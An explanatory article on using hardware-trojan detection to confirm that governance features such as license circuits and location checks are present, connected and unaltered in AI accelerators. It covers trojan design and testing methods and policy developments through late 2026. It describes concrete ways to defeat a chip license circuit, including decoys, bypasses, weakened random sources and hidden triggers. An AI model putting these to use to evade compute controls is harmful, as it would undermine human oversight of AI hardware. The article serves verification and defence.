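# Using Hardware Trojan Detection to Confirm Governance Features in AI Chips

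## Hardware trojans, chip testing and governance features

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry made during design or manufacture. It may leak a secret key, switch off a protection or ruin the chip, and it usually does nothing until a rare condition triggers it. Researchers have spent about two decades developing ways to find such changes in finished chips. Much of the early worry was about military systems, whose makers increasingly depended on factories they did not control.

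Several proposals would place a governance feature in or beside AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, to report, limit or license their use. Anyone who relies on such a feature, here called the verifier, needs evidence that the finished chip has it. Trojan detection is a search for circuitry that should not be there, while the verifier wants to confirm that the intended circuitry is present, that the chip's computation depends on it and that nobody has altered it. In both cases, the evidence has to come from a chip with billions of parts, most of them far too small to see with an ordinary microscope.

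### From design to finished chip

Engineers describe a chip's behavior as text in a hardware description language and buy ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers, from other firms. Software then translates the text into a netlist, a list of the chip's gates and the connections between them. A gate is a small circuit that computes a simple function of ones and zeros. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. The gates come from a library of standard cells, small circuits that are already drawn and tested. More software arranges the cells and runs wires between them to produce the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip.

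The layout goes to a foundry, the factory that makes the silicon. The foundry uses it to make masks, patterned plates through which light prints each layer onto a wafer. After weeks of processing, a saw cuts the wafer into separate dies. A packaging plant mounts each die on a base with electrical contacts. In an AI accelerator, the die usually sits next to stacks of memory. Test machines sort the working parts from the broken ones.

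Each step gives someone a chance to compromise the chips. A dishonest engineer or supplier of design blocks can add a trojan in a few lines of source code, and every chip will then carry it. A corrupted design tool can insert gates that appear in the netlist but not in the source code. An attacker at the foundry has only the layout geometry, but can edit the masks. The packaging plant cannot change the transistors, but it can mount a different die. A thief can swap finished parts in transit. A test house can pass chips it should reject.

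In *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection* (2010), Tehranipoor and Koushanfar sorted these steps by how far a buyer can trust them. They trusted design tools from established vendors, but not purchased blocks or standard cells. They were wary of fabrication, and trusted the final test only when the buyer runs it in its own test center. They judged that making the whole chain trustworthy would be prohibitively expensive and, with production spread around the world, nearly impossible. The alternative is to examine the chips when they come back, and trojan detection grew out of that approach.

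The supply chain for AI accelerators involves fewer companies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to NVIDIA's dominance in design and that of the Taiwanese foundry TSMC in fabrication. In the trojan literature, the buyer typically has an honest design and distrusts the factory. A verifier of governance features may have to distrust the designer, if the designer would rather sell chips without limits, and also the owner, who has physical possession of the chip for years after the last factory test.

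### Trigger and payload

Suppose an attacker wants to corrupt an adder, the circuit that sums two numbers. The attacker cuts one of its wires and inserts an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first input is the wire's original signal. The second comes from an AND gate whose inputs are 32 wires elsewhere in the chip. As long as any of those wires carries a 0, the AND gate outputs 0 and the XOR gate passes the original signal through unchanged. When all 32 carry a 1 in the same clock cycle, the AND gate outputs 1, the XOR gate flips the signal, and the sum is wrong.

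A trojan's trigger is the condition that activates it, here 32 ones at once. Its payload is what it then does, here flipping the bit. If the watched wires behaved like independent fair coins, the trigger would fire by accident once in 2^32 cycles on average, or about every four seconds at a billion cycles per second. With 64 wires, the average wait would be 585 years. The longer trigger needs 32 more two-input AND gates, in a chip that holds billions of gates.

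Other trojans respond to a counter, to temperature or to a radio signal, and some are always on. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar call a trojan "functional" if it adds or deletes transistors or gates, and "parametric" if it only modifies existing wires and logic, for example by thinning a wire so that it fails under heavy use. Payloads can change what the chip computes, degrade properties such as its speed, or send out secrets. Payloads of the first kind include those that remove or bypass existing logic. An attack on a governance feature would often be a trojan that does this to the feature.

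A trojan can be powerful even if it changes little of a chip's logic. The survey describes the Illinois Malicious Processor, for which Samuel King and colleagues altered the source code of Leon, an open processor design, and ran it on a reprogrammable chip. One of their attacks let an intruder log in without a password and with full control of the machine. The changes added less than 1% to the processor's logic, although the timing overhead was about 12%.

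### What factory tests look for

A production test checks whether the foundry manufactured a particular chip without defects. Test engineers use a fault model, which is a simplified description of how a defect behaves. In the stuck-at model, a defect holds one wire at 0 or 1 regardless of what the gates driving it compute. For each wire in the netlist, software works out an input pattern that would produce a wrong output if that wire were stuck. Fault coverage is the share of possible faults that these patterns expose.

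All those patterns come from the netlist of the intended design, which does not include the trojan's gates. A test set can check every wire of the adder for stuck-at faults without ever setting all 64 watched wires to 1 at the same time. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar therefore hold that even 100% coverage of every type of manufacturing fault guarantees nothing about trojans. An attacker chooses where to put a trojan, whereas dust causes defects at random locations.

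A governance feature is easier to test for than a trojan, because its gates are on the netlist and the test patterns exercise them. If someone simply deleted the block, the chip would probably fail. But the fault model covers only accidental damage, so it doesn't account for someone rebuilding the block to return all the expected answers without controlling anything.

### Detection and the golden chip

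Researchers have developed several kinds of methods specifically for detecting hardware trojans. Logic testing applies inputs chosen to activate a trojan's trigger and checks the outputs for errors. Side-channel analysis measures physical quantities that reveal internal activity, such as power draw, signal delay or electromagnetic emission, and can detect a trojan's gates even if the trigger never activates. Imaging removes the chip's layers one by one under a microscope and compares them with the layout. A fourth kind of method changes the design in advance so that later tampering is easier to detect. Imaging gives the most direct evidence, but it destroys the chip, and finding no trojan in one chip does not rule out trojans in the rest of the batch, since an attacker may have altered only some of them.

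Side-channel measurements are of little use without a reference, which is usually a golden chip, one that the inspector knows to be genuine. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe two ways to get one. Dakshi Agrawal and colleagues measured a set of chips and then reverse-engineered a few of them to confirm that they were clean. Xiaoxiao Wang and colleagues proposed testing several randomly selected dies exhaustively and accepting them as golden if their results agreed. The second method is cheaper, but it assumes that the attacker alters only some of the chips. If the change is in the mask, every die has it and the results still agree. They would also agree if the designer had secretly left a governance feature out of the layout.

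Even chips without trojans differ slightly in speed and power use, including neighbors on the same wafer, because of process variation, the physical differences between chips made from the same design. An inspector can reduce measurement noise by averaging repeated measurements, but this does not remove process variation, which is a property of the chip itself. The relative effect of process variation grows as transistors get smaller.

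The inspector therefore has to set a limit, which may fail genuine chips (false alarms) or pass chips with a trojan (misses). In an invented example, genuine chips draw 100 units of power on average in some test, in a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and a trojan adds 3 units. If the inspector rejects every chip above 104 units, about 2% of genuine chips fail and 69% of chips with the trojan pass. Lowering the limit to 102 reduces the misses to 31% but raises the false alarms to 16%.

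Moving the limit reduces one error only by increasing the other. Better measurement can reduce both, so several groups measure current at many separate power connections, each of which mainly feeds the circuitry around it. A small trojan then stands out more against its surroundings. If this cut the standard deviation in the example to 1 and left the 3-unit difference unchanged, a limit of 102 would give about 2% false alarms and 16% misses. For a verifier of governance features, a miss means that a chip operates without the control everyone believes it has. A false alarm can also be serious, since it may amount to accusing a company or a state of cheating.

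### Governance features for AI chips

The case for putting controls in hardware, according to O'Gara and colleagues, is that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas an accelerator is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time. Their paper, which came out of an August 2024 workshop, discusses features that fall broadly into location checks, usage reports and operating licenses.

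A location check gives evidence of where a chip is. In the ping-based version, a trusted server sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server. This works only if the key stays inside the chip, because an owner who extracts it can have another machine in a permitted country answer instead.

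Usage reports would let an outsider learn, for example, how much computation a training run used or what data went into it, without the developer handing over the model. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required US developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations; a trustworthy count from the chips could support such a report. O'Gara and colleagues also consider reports on which accelerators are wired together, since training frontier models requires very large clusters with fast links.

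An operating license goes further because the chip itself enforces it. The chip works, or works at full speed, only while it holds a valid license with the right cryptographic signature. A simple version is a license circuit, which checks the signature and slows the arithmetic units when there is no valid license. According to the paper, all these features need protection against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, and that protection still needs research.

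Any of the features can take one of three physical forms, and the form decides what an inspector could hope to find.

- **A dedicated circuit** has its own gates on the accelerator die. Trojan detection applies to it most directly, because adding, removing or rewiring it changes the silicon.
- **Firmware on an existing security processor** uses a small computer that the accelerator already contains for tasks such as checking its startup code. If the program sits in rewritable memory, the transistors are the same with the feature and without it, and a perfect match with the layout leaves the question of the program open.
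- **A separate chip** sits beside the accelerator, in the same package or on the circuit board. It is simpler and easier to examine on its own, but the wires between the two chips become a target.

### Law and products in late 2026

Smuggling has pushed location checks ahead of other governance features. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, calls location verification a key proposal for enforcing US export controls. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026: "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

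The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a legal requirement, but it was still a bill in early December 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic on-site audits, and must use techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. Such a law could take full effect without any new circuitry in the chips, and probably would, because new silicon takes so long to design that the deadline leaves little time for it. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that "periodic"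 does not mean unannounced, and that an owner who knows the audit date can hide things.

The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defense bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's text. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that on December 3 Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a slate of bills to restrict chip sales to China that committee members wanted in the final package.

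The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately agreed that the company could implement the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports this, citing an interview in MIT Technology Review. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, so Foster is the only source for the claim.

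NVIDIA's conduct since then fits Foster's account. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for export audits. NVIDIA introduced the tool in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. The tool is free and open source, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026); it also monitors the health of the machines and cryptographically checks the integrity of GPUs. It estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

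Fleet Intelligence is software that checks the location of chips already in use and does some reporting. NVIDIA presents it as a means of verification, not a way to slow or stop chips. Operating licenses are less far along. Foster told MIT Technology Review about plans for a stricter bill in the new year, which would require advanced GPUs to have a license to operate and to have that license checked before they could connect.

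## What it means for a feature to be present, connected and unaltered

A chipmaker could build into the silicon itself the kind of license requirement that Foster plans. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a design for this, and the license circuit is a simplified version of that design.

### The license circuit

The circuit has four parts: a key store, a random number source, a signature check and an enable line, which is a wire from the signature check to the chip's arithmetic units. The key store holds the public key of the authorizer, the body that issues licenses. Only the authorizer has the matching private key, which is needed to sign a license, but any chip with the public key can check the signature.

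When the chip powers on, a counter inside the signature check is at zero, so the enable line is 0 and the arithmetic units run at, say, one hundredth of full speed. The random number source produces a 128-bit number, which the owner sends to the authorizer. The authorizer signs it and returns the result as a license. The signature check confirms that the license is genuine and matches this number, then adds an allowance to the counter. The enable line switches to 1 and the chip runs at full speed. Every operation lowers the counter by one, and when it reaches zero, the line returns to 0 until the next license arrives. In Petrie's design, the controlled logic then stops completely, while O'Gara and colleagues allow either a shutdown or reduced capacity.

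The random number prevents the owner from using one license twice. Petrie estimates that after 36 trillion licenses, the chance that a new 128-bit number matches an old one is about 1 in 10^25. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a firmware version that uses serial numbers instead. Each license identifies one chip and carries a serial number, and the chip accepts only serial numbers higher than any it has already used. This works as long as the chip's record of past licenses survives a power cut and the owner cannot erase it.

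The block takes very little silicon. A compact signature check needs about 9,000 gates, and Petrie estimates that the whole block needs roughly 40,000 transistors, one two-millionth of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. Because the blocks are so small, Petrie proposes scattering thousands of them across the chip and giving each a small but necessary job, such as routing data, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them. One block is enough to illustrate what a verifier has to confirm.

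There are three claims to confirm about each chip. The license circuit is *present* if it exists on the die. It is *connected* if the arithmetic units can run at full speed only while the signature check has accepted a current license. It is *unaltered* if it matches its specification: the stored key is the authorizer's, nobody can predict the random numbers, the signature check accepts valid licenses and nothing else, and the circuit has no extra functions. A circuit can be present but not connected, and an altered circuit can still control the arithmetic units properly in normal use.

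### Five ways to fail

Suppose a tester runs the same large calculation on a chip twice, once with a valid license and once without. If the chip's licensing feature is intact, the first run is fast and the second is slow. This test catches some chips whose licensing feature has been defeated, but not all.

| Failure | What the chip contains | Claim that is false | Result of the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
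| Omitted | No license circuit | Present | Fast both times |
| Decoy | A circuit that accepts licenses and reports their status, but whose enable line leads nowhere | Connected | Fast both times, with correct status reports |
| Bypassed | A working circuit and a second route to full speed | Connected | Same as an honest chip, unless the calculation happens to use the second route |
| Weakened | A working circuit with a flaw, such as predictable random numbers | Unaltered | Same as an honest chip |
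| Hidden trigger | A working circuit that a secret signal switches off | Unaltered | Same as an honest chip until the signal arrives |

A decoy fools only a tester who relies on the status reports and never measures speed. Bypasses are harder to catch because they can take many forms, such as an extra wire or a test mode that the engineers never removed. Petrie describes an "execution bypass," in which the owner rewrites a program to use only the parts of the chip that no security block controls. For instance, if the enable line reached only the matrix multiplication units, the owner could move the work to the chip's general-purpose units, where it would run somewhat slower.

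Weakening the random source can be just as effective. If only 20 of the 128 bits are random and the rest never change, the source can produce only about a million different numbers. An owner of 10,000 chips who saves two licenses a day for each will collect 7.3 million in a year, enough to cover about 99.9% of the numbers the chips can produce. From then on the owner hardly needs the authorizer, although every signature is genuine and every check works as designed.

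An attacker could add a hidden trigger by reusing the trojan from the adder example. The XOR gate would go on the enable line, and a memory cell would keep the trigger on once it fires. Without a license, the line carries a 0. After the trigger fires, the XOR gate flips this to a 1, and the arithmetic units run at full speed.

### Reversing the burden of proof

A trojan test usually assumes that the chip is sound. The inspector compares a measurement of the chip with a reference and rejects the chip only if the two differ enough. A test that is poor at detecting differences therefore passes nearly every chip, and if the inspector takes no measurements, every chip passes.

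A confirmation test must start from the assumption that the feature is missing or defeated, and reject that assumption only on positive evidence. A poor test then correctly leaves the feature unconfirmed.

In the hypothetical power test described earlier, 98% of genuine chips passed, but so did 69% of chips with a trojan. Suppose the trojan is a bypass around the license circuit, and the verifier starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a chip has it. A pass raises the probability that the chip is sound from 50% to only 59%, so the test, already weak at detecting trojans, is nearly worthless for confirming that the license circuit hasn't been bypassed.

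The verifier could instead first decide what share of defeated chips may pass. If that share is 1%, the limit in the example has to drop from 104 units of power to about 98.3, and 80% of the genuine chips then fail too. Halving the standard deviation through better measurement reduces the share of genuine chips that fail to 25%. The reversed test needs much better measurements to be practical.

"Missing or defeated" covers many different chips, and evidence against one kind of defeat may have no bearing on another. For example, a correct reply to a license request is evidence against omission, but a decoy would give the same reply. An adversary who knows the test will choose the defeat it is worst at finding, so the 1% has to hold for that defeat, not just on average across all possible defeats.

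### Why confirmation includes a trojan search

Trojan detection and confirmation may look like separate jobs. The argument that confirmation includes part of trojan detection has three premises:

1. The license circuit governs a chip only if the chip cannot run at full speed without a valid license.
2. A single bypass or hidden trigger anywhere on the die makes that condition false, however well the license circuit itself works.
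3. A bypass or hidden trigger that someone adds on purpose is a hardware trojan, since it is a malicious change whose payload frees the arithmetic units.

Establishing that the circuit governs the chip therefore requires establishing that the chip has no trojan of this kind. Such a trojan may be tiny. In *TroLLoc*, a study of ways to harden chip layouts, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note that an advanced trojan called A2 may need only 20 placement sites, the narrow slots into which a layout's standard cells fit. Even a very densely packed layout has that many free.

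"Cannot" may be too strict a standard for attacks on one chip at a time. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorized use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more, so an attack that took a laboratory a month per chip might be tolerable. But the strict standard still matters for a bypass in the masks, which defeats the feature in every chip made from them with no further work.

The conclusion also covers only trojans that free the computation from the license circuit's control. A trojan that leaked the weights of a customer's model would not weaken that control. The customer would still want to know about it, and Petrie's security goals include preventing anyone from using the blocks to leak data, manipulate computations or stop legitimate work. If the verifier also has to satisfy the customer, most of the trojan problem returns.

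### Knowing where to look

The verifier has advantages over someone searching for a trojan, who does not know what the trojan does, where it sits or what triggers it. The verifier has a specification of the license circuit, knows where on the die it should be and can operate it at will with valid, expired and forged licenses.

The verifier can compare one chip's power draw with and without a license. Because both measurements come from the same chip, most of the process variation cancels out, and the comparison doesn't require a golden chip. If the arithmetic units slow down and draw less power every time a license expires, and recover every time a new one arrives, the verifier can rule out both omission of the feature and a simple decoy.

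The advantage is mostly limited to the license circuit, because a bypass can be anywhere with access to the arithmetic units, and the specification doesn't show where. Even inside the circuit, a verifier who can operate it at will may miss an alteration. Suppose the signature check also accepts any license that contains one secret 64-bit value. A verifier who tried a million forged licenses a second for a year would have less than a 2 in a million chance of finding that value.

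### Logic locking

The other option is to design the chip so that it cannot compute properly without the feature. A decoy or a cut wire would then make the chip useless. Engineers have already developed a similar technique, called logic locking, mainly to protect chip designs from copying.

The designer inserts extra gates, called key gates, into the circuit. A key gate might be an XOR gate that takes the original signal and one bit of a secret key as inputs. It passes the signal through unchanged if the key bit is 0 and flips it if the bit is 1. In some places the designer adds an inverter next to the key gate, so that the correct bit is 1. Someone who sees only the gates cannot easily tell which inverters belong to the original circuit and which to the lock. With 128 key gates there are 2^128 possible keys, and the chip does not work with a wrong one. A trusted party loads the right key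 into protected memory after manufacture.

Wang and colleagues use locking to defend against trojans, because a foundry that does not understand the circuit will have trouble choosing where to attach a trigger or a payload. Their layouts also leave the foundry little room to add either. They ran four published attacks on the locking and tried to insert actual trojans into benchmark designs. They report that the layouts resisted both.

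For the license circuit, a designer could replace the single enable line with 128 key lines that would carry the right key only while a license was valid. Without a license, the chip would then produce wrong results instead of running slowly. Correct results would show that something on the chip had supplied the key. Petrie gets a similar effect by having each security block do part of the chip's necessary work, so that removing the block also removes that work.

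But the key gates need not get their key from the license circuit. Because the key is the same every time, a hostile designer who knows it could store a second copy elsewhere on the die, with a trigger that connects the copy to the key gates. This bypass is bigger than one XOR gate, so it is easier to find, but the verifier still has to look for it.

Locking also gives less protection against an owner than against a foundry. Wang and colleagues consider only attackers who have the locked netlist and nothing else, because no working chip exists yet when the foundry inserts its trojan. The *TroLLoc* results therefore do not cover the owner of a licensed accelerator, who has a working chip. The owner can reverse-engineer the netlist from another copy and compare it with the working chip's outputs, ruling out wrong keys until the right one remains.

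Locking also does nothing about units the designer left unlocked. Petrie's remedy for execution bypass is to audit the physical layout and make sure that several security blocks control every path for computation and data. This amounts to searching the whole chip for one kind of trojan, so the argument still holds, though both replies make the search easier.

### Who wants the feature to fail

How hard it is to confirm a feature depends mostly on whom the verifier distrusts. Wang and colleagues make the usual assumption that the design is trustworthy and the attacker is inside the foundry. The verifier can then treat any difference between the layout and the chip as suspicious.

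If the designer wants the feature to fail, the layout cannot serve as a reference, because a bypass in the source code will appear in both the layout and every chip. The verifier must instead check the design against a specification that both sides agreed beforehand, then check the chip against the design. This is far from routine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names untrusted suppliers as an example of the "severe security challenges" facing verification features inside AI chips, and lists matching a scanned layout to its source description as an open research problem.

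An owner who wants to escape the license cannot change the masks, but can attack the finished chips. Petrie considers glitching, in which the attacker disturbs the voltage or fires a laser at the chip so that the circuit skips a check. An attacker could also edit the chip's circuits with a focused ion beam. Petrie expects the circuits of advanced chips to be too small for the most common ion-beam tools, and thousands of separate blocks would require thousands of precise edits per chip. But an inspection at the factory cannot rule out later tampering, and a later inspection requires the owner to make the chips available.

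The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret private project with a billion dollars to spend. The more ambitious version of the threat model assumes a state that holds the chips, openly tries to unlock them and may have helped design and manufacture them. Petrie proposes guarding against changes made before delivery by auditing the final design and by taking apart a random sample of chips and examining them under a microscope.

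### The H20 dispute

In 2025 China's government demanded evidence that the circuitry of an AI chip, NVIDIA's H20, did not allow outside control. NVIDIA had developed the H20 for China to comply with US export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April and lifted the block in mid-July. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company on July 31 over "backdoor safety risks." The regulator cited unnamed US AI experts as saying that NVIDIA had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. It also cited calls by US lawmakers to put tracking into exported chips.

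The regulator asked NVIDIA for explanations and "relevant proof materials," according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). A commentary in the state-run People's Daily then called for "convincing security proofs" (quoted in Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*). NVIDIA thus had to prove the absence of security risks in the H20.

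After denying that its chips had backdoors, NVIDIA argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a hardwired control creates a single point of failure for attackers to exploit. The post compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found basic flaws. Petrie's design addresses part of this objection because it has many blocks and stores no secret on the chip. But the authorizer's private keys remain an obvious target, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would stop for good. Petrie suggests backups and a rule that several parties must cooperate to use the keys.

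The post gives reasons why NVIDIA would not build a backdoor, but no measurements or design documents that the Chinese regulator could have checked. By mid-August Beijing was discouraging local companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

The license circuit would closely fit the regulator's description of a backdoor. To a Chinese buyer, it has the form of a trojan whose trigger is the end of a license and whose payload is a slowdown. To a US official who wants to stop smuggling, the same circuit is a safeguard, and the trojan would be whatever secretly turned it off. The worry had some basis, since Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster already wanted rules to prevent chips without a proper license from booting. The draft Chip Security Act did not go that far. *The Architecture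 of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft avoided language suggesting mandatory kill switches and that it prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that location checks based on signal delay need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. It adds that NVIDIA nevertheless treats tracking and backdoors as one problem because both risk losing foreign customers' trust. In its reply to China, NVIDIA defended software features that are optional and controlled by the user. Its location tool no longer fits that description, at least for foreign neoclouds. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, calls the wider compliance program a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

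If NVIDIA ever sold a chip abroad that contained a license circuit, the US government would want evidence that the circuit works and that no bypass exists, while the buyer would want evidence that the circuit does only what its published specification allows. Both could use the same inspection, because both need to know that the circuit is unaltered. However, a buyer who objects to any remote control would still reject the chip even if it passed.

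## Logic testing: the search for rare triggers

In a simple logic test, the tester sends a chip valid and forged licenses and observes how it responds. Such a test can find a trojan only if an input fires the trigger and the payload's error reaches an output.

When both happen, the evidence is unusually clear. Process variation doesn't affect whether an output bit is correct, so a trojan of a few gates is as easy to see as a large one. The hard part is firing the trigger. Suppose the trigger needs eight independent signals, each of which takes its rare value 10% of the time. A random input sets all eight with probability 0.1^8, or once in 100 million inputs. A tester that applies a billion inputs a second would fire it in a tenth of a second on average. A trigger that compares 64 bits with a secret value is as rare as the 64-wire trigger on the adder, so the same tester would take 585 years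 on average.

Real testers are much slower than this because they usually have to shift each input into the chip bit by bit. At 10,000 inputs a second, finding even the eight-signal trigger would take almost three hours per chip. Researchers therefore look for inputs that are more likely than random ones to fire an unknown trigger.

### How MERO chooses its inputs

Trying every possible trigger is impractical even for tiny circuits. Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues pointed out in *MERO* (2009) that a circuit with 451 gates has about a billion possible four-signal triggers. They adapted a technique from production testing, in which engineers test for each possible fault with several different inputs instead of one. They assumed that an attacker would build the trigger from internal signals that seldom take one of their two values. If a test set brings each of these signals to its rare value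 many times, in varied combinations, one of the inputs will probably bring all of the trigger's signals to their rare values at once.

The procedure starts from the trojan-free netlist:

1. Simulate the circuit with 100,000 random inputs and record how often each signal is 0 and how often it is 1. List every signal that takes one of the values at most 20% of the time.
2. For each random input, count the listed signals that take their rare value. Sort the inputs from the highest count to the lowest.
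3. Take the first input and flip one bit. Keep the change if the count rises, and undo it otherwise. Count only signals that have not yet taken their rare value N times. Repeat for every bit.
4. Add the improved input to the test set if it brings at least one of those signals to its rare value again.
5. Move on to the next input, and stop when every listed signal has reached N.

Chakraborty and colleagues set N to 1,000 in most experiments, although coverage in the two circuits they checked leveled off at about 200.

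The MERO paper also estimates roughly how often a trigger should fire. If a signal takes its rare value with probability p1, it takes about N/p1 random inputs to see that value N times. If the trigger's other signals are independent and take their rare values with probabilities p2, p3 and so on, the expected number of firings in those inputs is N × p2 × p3 × …. For four signals at 20% each and N = 1,000, that is 1,000 × 0.2^3 = 8 firings. For eight signals at 10% each, it is 1,000 × 0.1^7 = 0.0001 firings. MERO's improved inputs should cause more firings than this, because each one sets many signals to their rare values at once, but the formula shows how quickly triggers become harder to fire as they use more signals.

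### What MERO achieved

The researchers simulated eight standard benchmark circuits from the ISCAS collections, each with 1,010 to 6,500 signals. For each circuit, they generated up to 100,000 random trojans with two or four trigger signals and discarded those that no input could trigger. They then compared three sets of inputs. The table shows averages over the eight circuits.

| Inputs | Two-signal triggers fired | Two-signal trojans detected | Four-signal triggers fired | Four-signal trojans detected |
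|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production test | 74.6% | 58.1% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 98.8% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 99.4% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

Tests trigger more trojans than they detect because the payload's error does not always reach an output. The first row supports Tehranipoor and Koushanfar's warning that production tests guarantee nothing about trojans.

MERO's main advantage over random testing is that it needs fewer inputs. Its test sets averaged 14,534 inputs, about 85% fewer than the 100,000 random ones. It improved coverage by less, and in two of the eight circuits the random inputs fired more of the four-signal triggers. Random testing did so well because many of the triggers were easy to fire. Four independent signals at the 20% limit all take their rare values together about once in 625 inputs, so 100,000 random inputs would fire such a trigger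 about 160 times.

A trojan can also include a counter, so that it acts only after its trigger condition has occurred several times. In the three benchmark circuits that contain memory cells, adding a 32-state counter reduced the share of two-signal triggers activated by MERO from 98.6% to 92.6%, and the share activated by random inputs from 98.1% to 82.3%. A 32-state counter is small, and with a 40-bit counter the condition would have to occur about a trillion times.

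Jain, Zhou and Guin, in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, conclude that logic tests cannot detect trojans that count or use analog effects, because they are too difficult to activate. MERO's results show that this does not always hold for small counters, but it is plausible for the tiny A2 trojan. A2's trigger is a capacitor that gains a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches and leaks charge between switches, so it fires only if the wire switches enough times in quick succession. A test set can bring that wire to both 0 and 1 thousands of times without switching it fast enough to fire the trigger.

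### Larger triggers and better searches

*Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans* (Lyu and Mishra, 2021) showed MERO's weakness with larger triggers by retesting it on eight-signal triggers. Lyu and Mishra sampled 1,000 triggers in each of nine designs, including a memory controller and a small processor. They also used rarer signals than the MERO experiments, with a limit of 10% in the ISCAS circuits and 0.5% in the two larger designs. MERO fired 30.7% of the triggers on average, but only 0.2% in the processor. In one small circuit, it missed about half of the triggers even though every rare signal had taken its rare value at least 1,000 times.

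Lyu and Mishra's own method, TARMAC, looks directly for signals that can take their rare values together. The problem can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each rare signal and a line between two dots if some input gives both signals their rare values. All of a trigger's signals must be linked to one another, forming a clique. But a clique may not be a possible trigger, because three signals can be compatible in pairs even though no input gives all three their rare values. TARMAC therefore uses a solver, a program that finds an input meeting a set of logical conditions or shows that none exists.

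TARMAC starts with a random rare signal and tries to add the others in random order. It keeps each new signal if the solver can still find an input that sets the whole group. The solver's final input fires every trigger that an attacker could make from signals in that group. For a group of 200 signals, that includes about 55 trillion eight-signal triggers.

Lyu and Mishra prove that one input for every such maximal group would be the shortest test set that fires every possible trigger built from the listed signals. But the number of groups can grow as fast as 3^(n/3) for n signals, which is about 10^159 for a thousand signals. TARMAC samples the groups instead, so it isn't guaranteed to fire every trigger. With as many inputs as MERO, it fired 93.1% of the eight-signal triggers on average and 95.6% in the processor.

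Later researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and reward, to find large groups with fewer inputs. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) sets the reward to the square of the group's size. On the four circuits that allowed a fair comparison of all the methods, DETERRENT fired 95.75% of four-signal triggers, against 83.5% for TARMAC and 10% for a commercial production-test tool.

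Gohil and colleagues also report that DETERRENT needs 169 times fewer inputs on average across seven circuits. That average comes almost entirely from two circuits, where the reductions were 663 and 514 times. In the other five, the reduction ranges from almost nothing to about five times. The average leaves out a small processor, whose result may be more informative. On that processor, DETERRENT needed 1,304 inputs to fire 97% of the triggers, while TARMAC fired all of them with 25,000.

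All these methods need the netlist, which a buyer of finished chips rarely has. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from an open processor design that resembles the closed one. It identifies rare events in the open design, such as a misaligned memory access, and has a language model write programs that cause them. If a program fails, the model receives the error report and tries again. On a second processor with the same instruction set, the programs caused between 79% and 100% of the rarest events, depending on the part of the processor. On a third, with a different but similar instruction set, they caused 85%.

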